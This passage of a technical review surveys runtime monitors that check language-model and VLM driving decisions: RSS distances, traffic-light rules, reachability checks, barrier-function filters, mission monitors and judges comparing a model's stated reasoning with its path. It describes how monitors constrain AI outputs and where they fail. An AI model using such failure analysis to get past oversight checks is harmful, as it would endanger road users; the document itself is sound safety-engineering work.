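The most obvious safety rule, "never collide", is one of the least useful to a monitor. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbGuard* that by the time a car is about to break it, it may be too late to act. Their method learns from recorded runs how often each kind of situation leads to a violation, and warns when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. In driving tests, the longest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead, at a setting that raised no false alarms. The estimate depends on the new situation resembling the recorded ones.

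Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces the rule "never collide" with conditions on the present state. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They start from the legal duty of care and five common-sense rules. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, and should take care where visibility is poor and avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another.

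For a car following another in the same lane, RSS gives this minimum distance:

```
d_min = v·t + ½·a_acc·t² + (v + a_acc·t)²/(2·a_ego) − v_lead²/(2·a_lead)
```

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Unlike the German formula, this one includes the car's possible acceleration of up to *a_acc* until it reacts. With Lin and colleagues' braking limits and reaction time, and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the distance at 25 metres per second is about 40 metres instead of 36.

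The choice of braking limits matters more. In an example from Hasuo (2022), *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, the following car brakes comfortably at 4 m/s², the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the response time is 0.3 seconds. At 25 m/s, these values require a gap of about 50 metres.

RSS pairs each distance with a "proper response". When the gap becomes too short, the car must start braking by the end of its response time and then brake at no less than *a_ego* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents a rear-end collision covers the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as the assumptions allow while the car behind accelerates until it reacts. Because the vehicle ahead brakes harder, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both have stopped. The formula keeps the gap positive at both moments, and therefore throughout. The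 same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so it covers the whole journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later verified formal models of this case and of two cars driving towards each other.

Hasuo points out that RSS fits the Simplex architecture well. The monitor checks the distance condition, and the fallback controller carries out the proper response. The language model's output is unrestricted while the condition holds, because the proof does not depend on how the model works.

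The proof assumes that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than *a_lead* and never reverses. A car that hits a stationary lorry breaks this assumption because it stops far faster than brakes could stop it. To cover that case, the follower would have to treat the vehicle ahead as already stationary, and the German formula would then require a gap of 62 metres instead of 36. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this would make normal traffic impossible and want regulators to set reasonable values.

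A car that follows RSS should therefore not cause a crash, but it can still be in one. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot prevent neighbouring cars from swerving into it, whatever rules it follows. The German distance rule has the same limit.

### Deciding what to do at an amber light

Under the Vienna Convention, a vehicle may not pass the stop line on amber unless it is too close to stop safely. In *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025) turned this rule into a monitor that uses two distances from the line. *X*_C is the shortest distance in which the car can stop safely, and *X*_0 is the longest distance from which it can still clear the junction before the light turns red.

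Suppose a car approaches at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes comfortably at 3.5 metres per second squared. *X*_C is then 7 + 28 = 35 metres. The car covers 42 metres during a three-second amber and needs 20 metres of that to cross the junction, so *X*_0 is 22 metres. Between 22 and 35 metres from the line, the car can neither stop comfortably nor get across in time. Traffic engineers call this the dilemma zone.

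The monitor has three rules, in which *D* is the distance to the line and X means "at the next step":

```
G ( (red or amber) and D = X_C                   → X gentle braking )
G ( green before, amber now, and X_0 < D < X_C   → X emergency braking )
G ( green before, amber now, and D ≤ X_0         → X drive on )
```

In simulation, the monitor reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds, and the car broke no traffic-light rules at 30, 50 or 70 km/h. But within 25 metres of a junction, the system had trouble telling the relevant light from others nearby. In the worked example, that range includes the last few metres of the dilemma zone, where a mistake about the light is hardest to correct.

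The formulas also have gaps that a successful simulation may not reveal. Suppose the car rounds a bend and a light 20 metres ahead is already red. The first rule applies only at exactly 35 metres, and the other two only when green has just changed to amber, so none of them requires the car to brake.

The emergency-braking rule is also stricter than the law. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the example car needs 31.5 metres to stop. If the light changes when the car is 25 metres from the line, emergency braking would stop it 6.5 metres past the line, inside the junction. The Convention would allow the car to continue, and it would clear the junction about 0.2 seconds after the light turned red.

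Translating the formulas into code introduced further differences. The code replaces "*D* = *X*_C" with an inequality and a tolerance. This is an improvement because, even with many measurements a second, a car will rarely be recorded at exactly 35 metres. But where the first formula has "red or amber", the code tests for "red" or "red and amber together", the signal that comes before green. For the second rule, the printed snippets trigger emergency braking when the car is outside the dilemma zone, the opposite of what the formula requires, though code elsewhere in the program may correct this. Generating a monitor's code from the formal specification, as Rizaldi and colleagues did, is meant to prevent such slips.

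### AgentSpec's triggers, conditions and enforcement

A temporal formula specifies what must be true, but not what to do when it isn't. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a rule language for systems run by language models, in which a single rule contains both the check and the response. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as a change in the vehicle's state or the detection of a pedestrian. If all the conditions are true when the event occurs, the enforcement follows. It can stop the system, ask a person, ask the language model to reconsider or carry out a prepared action.

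One driving rule runs whenever the state changes and checks whether the vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres. If it is, the rule sets the planner's following distance to 10 metres and its overtaking distance to 20 metres, and changes other settings. The rule is easier to read than temporal logic, but its language has no operators for "always" or "eventually". Engineers have to program any duration inside a condition.

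Wang and colleagues tested the rules on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in eight scenarios where it had broken a traffic law, caused a collision or failed to finish its journey. Its failures included running a red light, driving faster than 30 km/h in fog or rain, and getting stuck behind a stationary vehicle. With hand-written rules, Apollo complied in every run.

That result shows the rules can correct known faults. It gives little evidence about new ones, because the rules came from earlier work on repairing the same set of violations. The test adjusted Apollo's motion planner, so it does not show how well the rules would restrain a language model that chooses manoeuvres.

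The researchers then used o1, a language model from OpenAI, to write the rules. Its rules prevented the violation in five of the eight scenarios. In two of the other three, the rules did not specify the right behaviour at traffic lights, and in the third they applied the bad-weather speed limit only to the fast lane.

Even a rule that passed could be poor. To prevent collisions, o1 wrote a rule that stops the car suddenly whenever an obstacle comes within five metres. At 30 km/h, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs almost six metres to stop, not counting reaction time. The rule would act too late for a stationary obstacle at that speed, and would cause needless stops in slow traffic. o1 dates from 2024 and newer models may write better rules, but someone still has to check them. Rules also need checking in RoboGuard, a safety layer for robots in which a language model writes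 the rules for each situation.

### How specifications fail

A monitor can apply its rules perfectly and still permit a crash, or block a sensible manoeuvre, because the rules themselves are wrong.

Rules can conflict. In the German code, the sentence after the safe-distance rule forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. In the junction case, the conflict between these two rules eliminated GPT-4o's last proposal. A court might well regard an unsafe gap as a compelling reason, but Lin and colleagues' formula allows only one reason, carrying out the car's fail-safe plan, so the conflict came partly from making the law precise.

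RSS avoids many conflicting demands on the car because its rules for following other vehicles only limit the car's acceleration or require it to brake. Software can calculate a limit for each nearby vehicle and apply the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would fail if a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because it might have to accelerate and brake at once.

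Some rules depend on interpreting what a person is doing. "Obey the officer" is easy to write in logic as "if an officer signals the car to stop, the car stops", but no calculation from positions and speeds can show that a person in the road is an officer or what a raised hand means. A VLM could suggest an answer, but the monitor cannot verify it. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) shows that engineers can make many ambiguous junction rules concrete. This works when a measurable quantity can replace the vague term, as stopping distance does for "far enough", but there is no such quantity for a gesture.

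Other failures come from the predicates. In *A Control Architecture for Provably-Correct Autonomous Driving*, Aasi, Vasile and Belta simplify a distance check in their planner by treating vehicles as points and adding the gaps along two perpendicular axes. They argue that a total of at least 1 metre ensures a safe distance of 1 metre. But two points half a metre apart on each axis pass this check, even though they are only 0.71 metres apart in a straight line. A later check in their system compares the vehicles' outlines and would catch the error.

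A correct predicate can still give the wrong result if its measurements are inaccurate. At 25 metres per second, if the car overestimates the speed of the vehicle ahead by 1 metre per second, the safe distance calculated with the German formula is about two metres too short. Engineers can allow for errors of this size by using the worst-case value within the sensor's known accuracy.

Such allowances don't help when the car fails to detect the vehicle ahead. The rule "If a vehicle is ahead, keep a safe distance" counts as satisfied whenever no vehicle is ahead, so a monitor that has not detected the vehicle will report that the car is obeying the rule, even just before a collision. Hasuo mentions proposals to use a neural network's confidence scores or to look for disagreement between sensors. These may reveal some missed objects, but not those that every sensor misses.

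Some situations also have no written rule. RSS needs a separate rule and proof for each type of scenario, and Hasuo accepts that the number of scenarios is huge. Hasuo suggests enforcing the existing rules and otherwise relying on the complex controller. That is reasonable for a controller with a good record, but a language model's errors are hardest to predict in rare and unfamiliar scenes.

Finally, a monitor cannot settle some rules by watching a car for any finite time. It can detect a breach of "never collide", but can never confirm that the rule will hold for the rest of the journey. It can confirm "eventually move out of the junction" once the car does so, but can never refute it, because a car that has blocked the junction for an hour might still move in the next second. It can neither confirm nor refute "whenever the car is stuck, it eventually gets free".

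A monitor can check such rules if they include a deadline. After ten seconds, it can tell whether a car has obeyed "Leave the junction within ten seconds", although a car waiting for a slow pedestrian may trigger a false alarm. Ending the trace at a fixed time also lets the monitor reach a definite verdict, but only about the period the trace covers. A manoeuvre can satisfy every rule for 2.5 seconds and still leave the car unable to avoid a crash a moment later, so Lin and colleagues also require a fail-safe plan that ends in a state the car can safely remain in.

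## Checking a proposed manoeuvre before the vehicle carries it out

The monitor evaluates a formula over a sequence of states, but a manoeuvre that a language model has only proposed has not yet produced one. "Accelerate and follow the lane" could mean light acceleration or full throttle, and each version would take the car through different states. Reachability analysis considers all the versions together, and the monitor rejects the manoeuvre if none of them is safe.

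### Computing where the car could be

The calculation moves forward in short time steps and does the same work at each one:

1. Take every state the car might be in, and compute every state it could reach by the next step within its limits on speed and acceleration.
2. Remove the states in which the car would overlap with space that another road user may occupy.
3. Remove the states that break a traffic rule or contradict the manoeuvre.
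4. Reject the manoeuvre if nothing remains. Otherwise continue from what is left.

Each step starts only from the surviving states, so the monitor never counts a position the car could reach only by driving through another vehicle.

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and can brake or accelerate at up to 6 metres per second squared. Another vehicle is 18 metres ahead at the same speed. After two seconds, the front of the car could be between 8.3 metres (stopped after full braking) and 32 metres (full acceleration) beyond its starting point. The proposed manoeuvre is "accelerate", which Lin and colleagues define as speeding up by more than 0.2 metres per second squared throughout. This narrows the range to between 20.4 and 32 metres.

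Now suppose the vehicle ahead might brake at up to 12 metres per second squared. It could stop within 4.2 metres, so the monitor must treat all the space beyond 22.2 metres as possibly occupied. Only the strip from 20.4 to 22.2 metres remains. At 2.2 seconds even the gentlest acceleration has carried the car past the end of the strip, so the set is empty and the monitor rejects the manoeuvre.

In symbols, with *φ* standing for the manoeuvre's formula combined with any traffic rules, and *h* for the number of steps:

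```
R_k(φ) = all states the car can reach at step k
         without entering a forbidden state at any step up to k,
         along a path that satisfies φ

accept only if R_k(φ) is non-empty for every k from 0 to h
```

Software generally can't compute these sets exactly, so Lin and colleagues compute slightly larger sets that are certain to contain the exact ones. They treat the car as a point that can accelerate sideways at up to 4 metres per second squared without steering. If the larger set is empty, the exact one is too, so rejections are reliable. Acceptances are less reliable because the larger set might contain only movements that a real car can't make. A planner still has to find a path inside the set that the car can drive.

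Some monitors apply the sets the other way round. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes a server that computes every position a robot might reach while carrying out one specific command. The server accepts the command only if that whole region avoids the obstacle and stays inside a safe corridor. Otherwise, it orders the robot to replan or hold still. Here the enlargement makes acceptances trustworthy but causes some extra rejections. This test suits a trajectory or a precise command, while Lin and colleagues' test suits a broad manoeuvre that a planner can still carry out in many ways.

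Either test can give a wrong result if the software has the car's position wrong or the car doesn't move as the model predicts. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) handles the uncertain position by starting from a series of increasingly large nested regions. To evaluate the motion model, the researchers replayed runs and checked at each moment whether the computed set contained the car's path. They found that a simple steering model predicted a real car's behaviour accurately. The car's computers took at most 0.1 seconds to predict three seconds ahead.

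### What GPT-4o contributes

At the German junction, SanDRA ran this check on GPT-4o's three proposals. The first two produced empty sets. The third, "decelerate, follow lane", produced a non-empty set, and the planner looked for a path only inside it, which was quicker than searching everywhere the car could go. When Lin and colleagues added the traffic rules, the third proposal failed the check too.

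GPT-4o's role was to choose the order of the checks. SanDRA's four speed actions and three lane actions make only 12 pairs, and the monitor could check all 12 in less time than GPT-4o took to answer. The language model is therefore useful only if it picks better manoeuvres from the safe ones.

In 800 recorded city scenes, at least one of GPT-4o's top three proposed manoeuvres passed the monitor's check in 99.8% of cases on average. The test left out the traffic rules because many of the recorded human drivers broke them. It also used the movements that other vehicles actually made, so the monitor had a perfect forecast of those movements.

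Forecasting further ahead didn't lower the share of these scenes with a safe proposal, even though it is a stricter test. A lane change passes only if the car reaches the new lane before the forecast ends, so with a very short forecast the check rejects some lane changes only because they are unfinished.

### The likeliest path and every permitted path

A monitor that uses the most likely path predicts one future for each road user. In their motorway simulations, Lin and colleagues assumed that every other vehicle would hold its speed. Under that assumption, the car in the worked example could accelerate gently for 13 seconds before reaching the vehicle 18 metres ahead, so the monitor would accept the manoeuvre. That decision would usually be right, but not if the driver ahead braked hard.

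Set-based prediction covers every movement that the assumptions permit. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes the usual method, which computes all the space another car could occupy and then removes whatever would break a traffic rule. At a no-passing sign, for example, the monitor can disregard futures in which the other car overtakes. The paper improves on this method by computing the set of all legal behaviours directly. The resulting region still contains every legal movement but is smaller, so the monitored car has more room.

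Leaving illegal movements out of the predictions assumes that other drivers will obey traffic rules. The monitor therefore offers no protection against an oncoming driver who swerves across the centre line. If it had to allow for such a swerve at any moment, it would approve few manoeuvres on a two-way road.

The check must also include predictions for road users the car can't see. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) assumes that unseen space might contain a road user and considers a range of possible positions and speeds. A car approaching a blind corner must therefore be able to stop for a vehicle that might be there. In three simulated junctions, a planner using this method prevented every collision while keeping a reasonable pace. It did cause some late, uncomfortable braking, which the paper suggests reducing by keeping track of which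 hidden areas the car has recently seen to be empty.

### What the guarantee assumes

A check that looks 1.6 seconds ahead, as SanDRA's set-based check did on the motorway, would accept "accelerate" in the worked example, because the set doesn't become empty until 2.2 seconds. But after 1.6 seconds, even the gentlest version of the manoeuvre has taken the car 16.3 metres and brought its speed to 10.3 metres per second. The car then needs 8.9 metres to stop, and the vehicle ahead might already be stationary 5.9 metres away. If so, the car would hit it at about 6 metres per second.

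The remedy is to require a complete escape plan as well, as *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) argues. At each step, the car follows its preferred plan only if it would still have a safe fallback at the next step, whatever other road users do within their reachable sets. If no plan qualifies, the car carries out the fallback it found one step earlier. The car therefore always has a safe path, provided that it had one at the start and that the computed sets include everything others might do. In the worked example, the car would have to start braking within about 1.3 seconds.

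Lin and colleagues rely on the same kind of proof. On a motorway, their fallback might end with the car following the traffic under a cruise controller that has its own proof of correctness. The guarantee then holds if:

- the car starts with a valid fallback;
- it has detected every relevant road user, or allowed for a hidden one;
- nobody accelerates or brakes by more than 12 metres per second squared, or breaks a traffic rule that the prediction relies on;
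- the car itself can brake and steer as well as the calculation supposes.

None of these conditions mentions the language model, so a worse model makes the fallback run more often but doesn't invalidate the proof.

The condition on braking and steering fails easily in bad weather. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits tuned for dry asphalt are unsafe on ice, and that limits cautious enough for ice severely restrict a car on dry asphalt. Braking and cornering also share the same grip. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the tyres can supply about 2.9 metres per second squared in total. Taking a bend of 40 metres' radius at 10 metres per second uses 2.5 of that, which leaves about 1.5 for braking under the usual friction-circle rule. A monitor that assumed 6 would overestimate the available braking by a factor of four.

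Yang and colleagues use a VLM to set the limits. Every two seconds it labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting from the camera image. Software converts the labels into a friction value and a measure of visibility, and a conventional controller drives within the resulting limits, updating its commands 20 times a second. In simulation the car completed every trial, while a conventional controller alone did not. But this puts a language model in the safety layer. If the VLM labels black ice as a wet road, the limits will be wrong and the proof that depends on them won't apply.

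### Results on a simulated motorway

Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, a driving system in which a language model makes the decisions using remembered experience. They tested both systems on a four-lane motorway, the same motorway with denser traffic, and a five-lane motorway with the denser traffic. In each setting, each system drove three times from each of ten starting situations. The table lists the settings in that order.

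| System | Runs without a collision | Steps spent on fail-safe actions | Average distance in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3%, 53.3%, 76.7% | none available | 117, 95, 102 m |
| SanDRA, likeliest path | 83.3%, 73.3%, 83.3% | 6.5%, 6.8%, 7.3% | 114, 94, 99 m |
| SanDRA, likeliest path and traffic rules | 100%, 96.7%, 100% | 25.2%, 25.0%, 26.1% | 84, 68, 73 m |
| SanDRA, set-based | 100%, 100%, 100% | 3.8%, 7.4%, 7.9% | 114, 89, 86 m |
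| SanDRA, set-based and traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | 25.9%, 26.9%, 25.8% | 86, 70, 72 m |

Checking manoeuvres against other vehicles' most likely paths did not reliably improve safety. In the lightest traffic, there were five crashes in 30 runs with this check, compared with two for DiLu, which had no such check. The monitor did intervene, but Lin and colleagues write in the first version of their paper that interventions "can still come too late". By the time another vehicle departed from its predicted path, the car sometimes had no safe action left. With the traffic rules added, one run in dense traffic still ended in a collision, although the car spent a quarter of its time on fail-safe actions.

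Set-based prediction removed the collisions, and without traffic rules it reduced the distance covered only modestly. The car travelled 2% less far than DiLu in the lightest traffic and 16% less far on the five-lane road. But its driving was rough. It followed the rule against needless hard braking in only about half of the time steps, compared with between half and four-fifths for DiLu.

The traffic rules restricted the car much more. With set-based prediction, they raised fail-safe actions to about 26% of steps, and in the lightest traffic the car covered 27% less distance than DiLu. Much of this is because most runs started with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it had to brake hard at once to restore a legal gap. Each run lasted only six seconds, so a second and a half of braking at the start accounts for the whole 26%. A car that joined the traffic at a legal distance would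 probably brake far less, but the experiment doesn't measure that.

The runs were also too short to establish a low crash rate, since thirty of them amount to three minutes of driving per setting. The simulated drivers followed a standard model of smooth car-following, so they probably never braked at anything like 12 metres per second squared. The perfect score is consistent with the proof, but the runs hardly tested the worst cases the proof covers.

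### Changing an action instead of rejecting it

SanDRA either accepts a manoeuvre or discards it. A filter based on a control barrier function instead alters the model's command only as much as safety requires. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes such filters as a way to adjust a language model's commands before they reach the vehicle.

The engineer chooses a function *h* of the vehicle's state that is positive or zero when the state is safe. The filter then limits how fast *h* may fall:

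```
condition:  dh/dt ≥ −α·h
filter:     of all commands that meet the condition,
            choose the one closest to the model's command
```

When the vehicle is far from danger, *h* is large and the condition hardly restricts its movement. As *h* approaches zero, the rate at which it may decrease also approaches zero, so the vehicle slows its approach to the boundary and never crosses it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second behind one travelling at 18. *h* is the gap minus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds, and *α* is 0.5 per second. The condition then limits the car's acceleration to at most (18 − 20 + 0.5*h*)/1.5. At a gap of 36 metres, *h* is 6 and the limit is 0.67 metres per second squared. If the language model outputs 1, the filter reduces it to 0.67. At 31 metres the limit is −1, so the car must brake at least gently, whatever the model outputs. If the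 model outputs harder braking, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Unlike a filter, a Simplex monitor either accepts the whole command or replaces it. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) defines the monitor's test as whether the command leads to a safe state one step later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) compares a Simplex monitor with a filter on a simple simulated object moving towards a limit. The monitor switched straight from full acceleration to full braking, and in one version the object still overshot the limit while braking, so a designer would have to add a buffer. The filter intervened gradually, but it began holding the object back slightly earlier.

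The gradual version is clearly better for passengers and for the driver behind, but it depends on a good choice of *h*. In the example, if the vehicle ahead were travelling at only 5 metres per second at a gap of 31 metres, the condition would require braking at 9.7 metres per second squared, but the car can brake at no more than 6. No permitted command would exist, and the guarantee would fail. A sound *h* must account for the car's braking ability, so it ends up resembling the safe-distance formula.

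The filter also needs a prediction of how *h* will change. *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026) builds its barrier directly from the shortest distance that a laser scanner measures, and acknowledges that this gives up the classical guarantee. The scanner's reading captures only part of the surroundings and may change abruptly when a new object comes into view.

A more basic difficulty is that the closest safe command may be useless. If a VLA steers straight at an obstacle, a filter can leave the vehicle safe but stuck at the edge of the danger zone indefinitely. In *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with simulated robot arms. Their filter checks the next several actions the VLA has predicted. If these run into an obstacle, it compares detours to the left and right, and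 adds a preference for the better one to the usual preference for staying close to the VLA's command. The safety condition stays as strict as before.

The detours raised the share of tasks completed without a collision to 49.7%, from 47.2% with a plain filter on the same VLA. The gain was small and uneven across groups of tasks. One group improved from 41% to 55%, while another fell from 74% to 68%.

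Both filters enforced a condition that is supposed to rule out collisions, yet the arms collided in about a third of all attempts. The condition protects a simplified arm from a simplified obstacle (an inflated ellipsoid), so the collisions presumably happened where the simulation differed from this model. A car with a barrier filter faces the same risk whenever its model of the scene is wrong.

The choice between the two methods depends largely on what the language model outputs. A filter makes small changes to a command, so it suits steering and acceleration values but not manoeuvres such as "move to the right lane". Designers can also divide the work between the language model and a planner, as *LA-RL* (2025) does for motorway driving. The language model guides the choice of action, and a planner with built-in barrier conditions produces the movement. The paper reports better safety and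 efficiency than existing methods in simulation.

### Checking routes and missions

A car that turns right after an instruction to turn left may hit nothing and break no rule. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) observes that monitors based on distances and speeds are not designed to detect a misread direction. Checking two or three seconds ahead wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because any harm would come minutes later. For example, a delivery might be missed, a lorry might reach a bridge too low for it, or an electric bus might not have enough charge to return to the depot.

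Set-based predictions soon cover the whole road, so extending the forecast is a poor way to check further ahead. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022; not the Lin behind SanDRA) combines two kinds of check. Reachability analysis covers collisions in the near future. For the longer term, the paper uses a theorem prover in advance to derive conditions under which the car can still reach its next waypoint at the right speed. The proof covers an unlimited time horizon, and the monitor only has to put current measurements into an inequality. However, such proofs take more human effort and usually need a simpler model of the car.

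The two verdicts place the car in one of three zones. In the green zone, the car is safe from collision and can reach the waypoint. In the yellow zone, it is still safe from collision but no longer guaranteed to reach the waypoint. The monitor leaves the neural network in control there because the network may recover by itself. Only the red zone, where the car is at risk of collision, triggers the fallback, which steers towards the last state that met both conditions. This avoids interventions over small deviations. The researchers tested the method on a simulated model racing car.

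*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) treats a failing mission as reason enough to intervene. Its monitor has data on the checkpoints the car must visit, the areas it must avoid, its goal and its remaining fuel. Before the car acts on a command, the monitor simulates the next few steps and rejects the command if the car would come too close to another vehicle or the road edge, or if the mission would become impossible.

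Researchers compared a mission-level monitor with three that checked only driving safety by deliberately corrupting the high-level commands in a motorway simulator. Some faults made the car skip a checkpoint, others sent it into a restricted area, and others delayed it too long to finish its mission. Each monitor was tested in 108 runs. Without any monitor, the car completed 44% of its missions. With the driving-safety monitors, it completed between 40% and 48%, and none of them detected a mission fault. The mission-level monitor detected faults in 59% of runs and raised the completion rate to 73%.

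Faults had to be detected early enough to save the mission. A monitor that examined only the mission's current state noticed faults in 41% of runs, but the success rate stayed at 44% because it was usually too late to recover. The forecast also had to reach far enough ahead. With the mission-level monitor, just over half of the runs succeeded when it forecast one or two steps ahead, and 72% succeeded when it forecast four. Forecasting more than four steps ahead brought almost no further improvement.

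The false-alarm rate was less certain. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected 1% of good commands when it looked one step ahead, 8% at four steps, 11% at six and 2% at eight. This erratic pattern probably reflects a small sample, since the success rates printed beside these figures are all multiples of one-sixth.

Thirty of the protected runs still failed. The fallback, which keeps to the lane and slows down, had activated in all of them, and 24 breached the basic driving-safety limits. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the weakness lies mainly in recovery rather than detection. This is mostly fair, although in nine of the 30 runs the monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all.

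The commands came from a rule-based planner and, in a smaller trial, a neural network trained by trial and error, not from a language model. With the neural network, success rose from 28% to 75%. The faults resemble mistakes a language model could make, but the researchers chose to inject them near checkpoints and boundaries. A real model's mistakes might be subtler or more varied.

A mission monitor can also miss a hazard because the command doesn't mention it. Suppose the rule is "never enter the construction area", and a language model plans the single action "go to the laboratory". A monitor that checks only the plan accepts it, even if the only road to the laboratory runs through the construction area. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by expanding each command into the places the robot would pass through.

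GARV takes a map in the form of a graph, the plan, the safety rule and an "action contract", which lists the routes that the navigation software might choose for each command. It then checks each of those routes against the rule. GARV certifies the plan if no route breaks the rule, and otherwise returns a route that does as a counterexample. If the navigation software accepts route instructions, GARV also searches for the most efficient safe route.

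Checking only the route that the software selects can miss an unsafe route that it is also permitted to take. In one of the test cases, two routes to the goal were equally short, but only one was safe. If the software selected the safe route, the check would pass, although the software could take the unsafe one next time.

Das and colleagues first built 28 cases by hand. GARV exposed all 12 hidden hazards, accepted the 14 safe plans and rejected the two openly unsafe ones, which was expected because the cases were designed around this weakness. They then gave RoboGuard 14 plans from SPINE, a planner that uses a language model. RoboGuard had the correct rule about the construction area every time, yet it accepted two plans whose routes went through the area. Another five plans produced no verdict, because SPINE described an inspection by naming an object and a question, while RoboGuard's checker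 was built to take a single item. A vehicle maker who combines a planner and a monitor from different suppliers could meet the same problem, and would have to decide in advance to treat an error as a rejection.

GARV may be more than an engineer needs for simple prohibitions. In tests on 30 generated maps with a hazard on the shortest route, each run under three limits on detour length, it found a safe route in 72 of 90 cases. Deleting the forbidden place from the map and running an ordinary route search gave the same result as GARV in all 90. GARV is worth the added complexity when the order of events matters, as in "enter the yard only after passing the checkpoint", or when someone has to certify every route the vehicle might take.

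All of these tests ran offline on fixed maps and were meant for robots, not road vehicles. The certificate depends on the map and the contract being correct. For example, GARV will certify a route through roadworks that began after the map was made.

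## Checking the model's reasoning and its reading of the scene

A planned path can pass every check on distances, speeds and routes even when the model has misinterpreted the road. For example, a car that misreads a temporary "no entry" sign on an empty street will hit nothing, and rules about positions won't stop the turn if the monitor's map lacks the sign. If a VLA writes out its reasoning, a monitor can check that too. In one case from Yu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning was to change lane to the left because of slower traffic, but its path crossed the junction into oncoming vehicles. Software that compares the two outputs can detect this contradiction without a rule written for that junction.

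### Comparing the explanation with the path

Yu and colleagues collected their 150 explanations and paths by running Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recordings of real drives. They judged each explanation from the video without looking at the path, so that a good path could not make a false explanation seem true. Fifty explanations failed, 43 of them because the images did not support what the model described. One mentioned a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Explanations of routine driving were sound most often. Of those about keeping to a lane, 61 of 75 were sound, compared with 16 of 42 about changing lanes.

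For each of the 100 sound explanations, the researchers then labelled whether the path carried out the stated manoeuvre and, separately, whether it was safe. One person labelled most of the pairs. A second person relabelled ten and agreed on all of them, but ten is a small sample for checking judgements this subjective.

Their simplest monitor translates both the explanation and the path into actions from a fixed list, such as "gentle deceleration" or "steer left", and raises an alarm if the actions differ. It found only 9 of the 26 mismatches and raised 13 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs, partly because a model can describe the same manoeuvre in many ways.

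The other monitors leave the comparison to a second language model, the judge. It receives the explanation and the planned positions and speeds at 0.8-second intervals, and scores their consistency from 1 to 5. A score of 2 or less triggers the alarm. Judges that had only these numbers often mistook bends in the road for manoeuvres. In one case, Alpamayo's explanation was that it would keep its lane, which curved left. The planned path drifted 35 metres to the left of the car's initial heading, which looks like a turn, but it stayed within 3.7 metres of the lane's centre.

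The "lane-aware" monitor adds the second measurement:

```
e(t, r) = sideways distance at time t from the path
          to the centre line of route r
route   = the r with the smallest total of e(t, r)² along the path
alarm   if the judge, given the path and e(t, route), scores 2 or less
```

The table compares four judges, using counts calculated from the published rates. In each pair of numbers, the first is the result without lane data and the second is the result with it.

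| Judge | Mismatches found, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | Median time per check, with lane data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (small, run locally) | 22, 23 | 28, 16 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19, 21 | 16, 7 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18, 21 | 15, 4 | not timed |
| Jev 1.14 (gives a verdict without writing text) | 21, 23 | 28, 22 | 0.10 s |

Lane data reduced false alarms for every judge and mattered more than the choice of judge. DeepSeek with lane data did better than Opus without it. Some errors remained because the judges had no data on other vehicles. For example, when Alpamayo's explanation was that it would keep its distance from a slow vehicle, judges treated slight acceleration as closing the gap, although a human had labeled the path as matching the explanation.

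The study reports no lead time, because the researchers ran the monitors on recordings and no alarm changed the driving. Response times still limit how much warning each monitor could give. Alpamayo's path covers 6.4 seconds, so an alarm from DeepSeek would typically arrive with at most 2.65 seconds of the path left, and by then Alpamayo would have issued 37 newer plans. Qwen's verdict would arrive long after the car had driven the path. Jev is fast enough to check almost every plan, but it raised false alarms on 30% of the matching pairs.

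With Qwen as the judge, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches found from 88% to 60%.

Mismatches are also an imperfect sign of danger. Most of the mismatched paths were safe, so even a perfect mismatch detector would have raised 19 alarms on safe paths. It would also have missed the two unsafe paths that matched their explanations. In a separate set of scenes that the researchers picked for their hazards, 10 of the 15 unsafe paths were mismatched.

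These results also depend on people removing the unsound explanations beforehand. A monitor in a car would have to handle the unsound ones too, and nobody has yet shown that software can filter them out.

### Monitors that ignore the explanation

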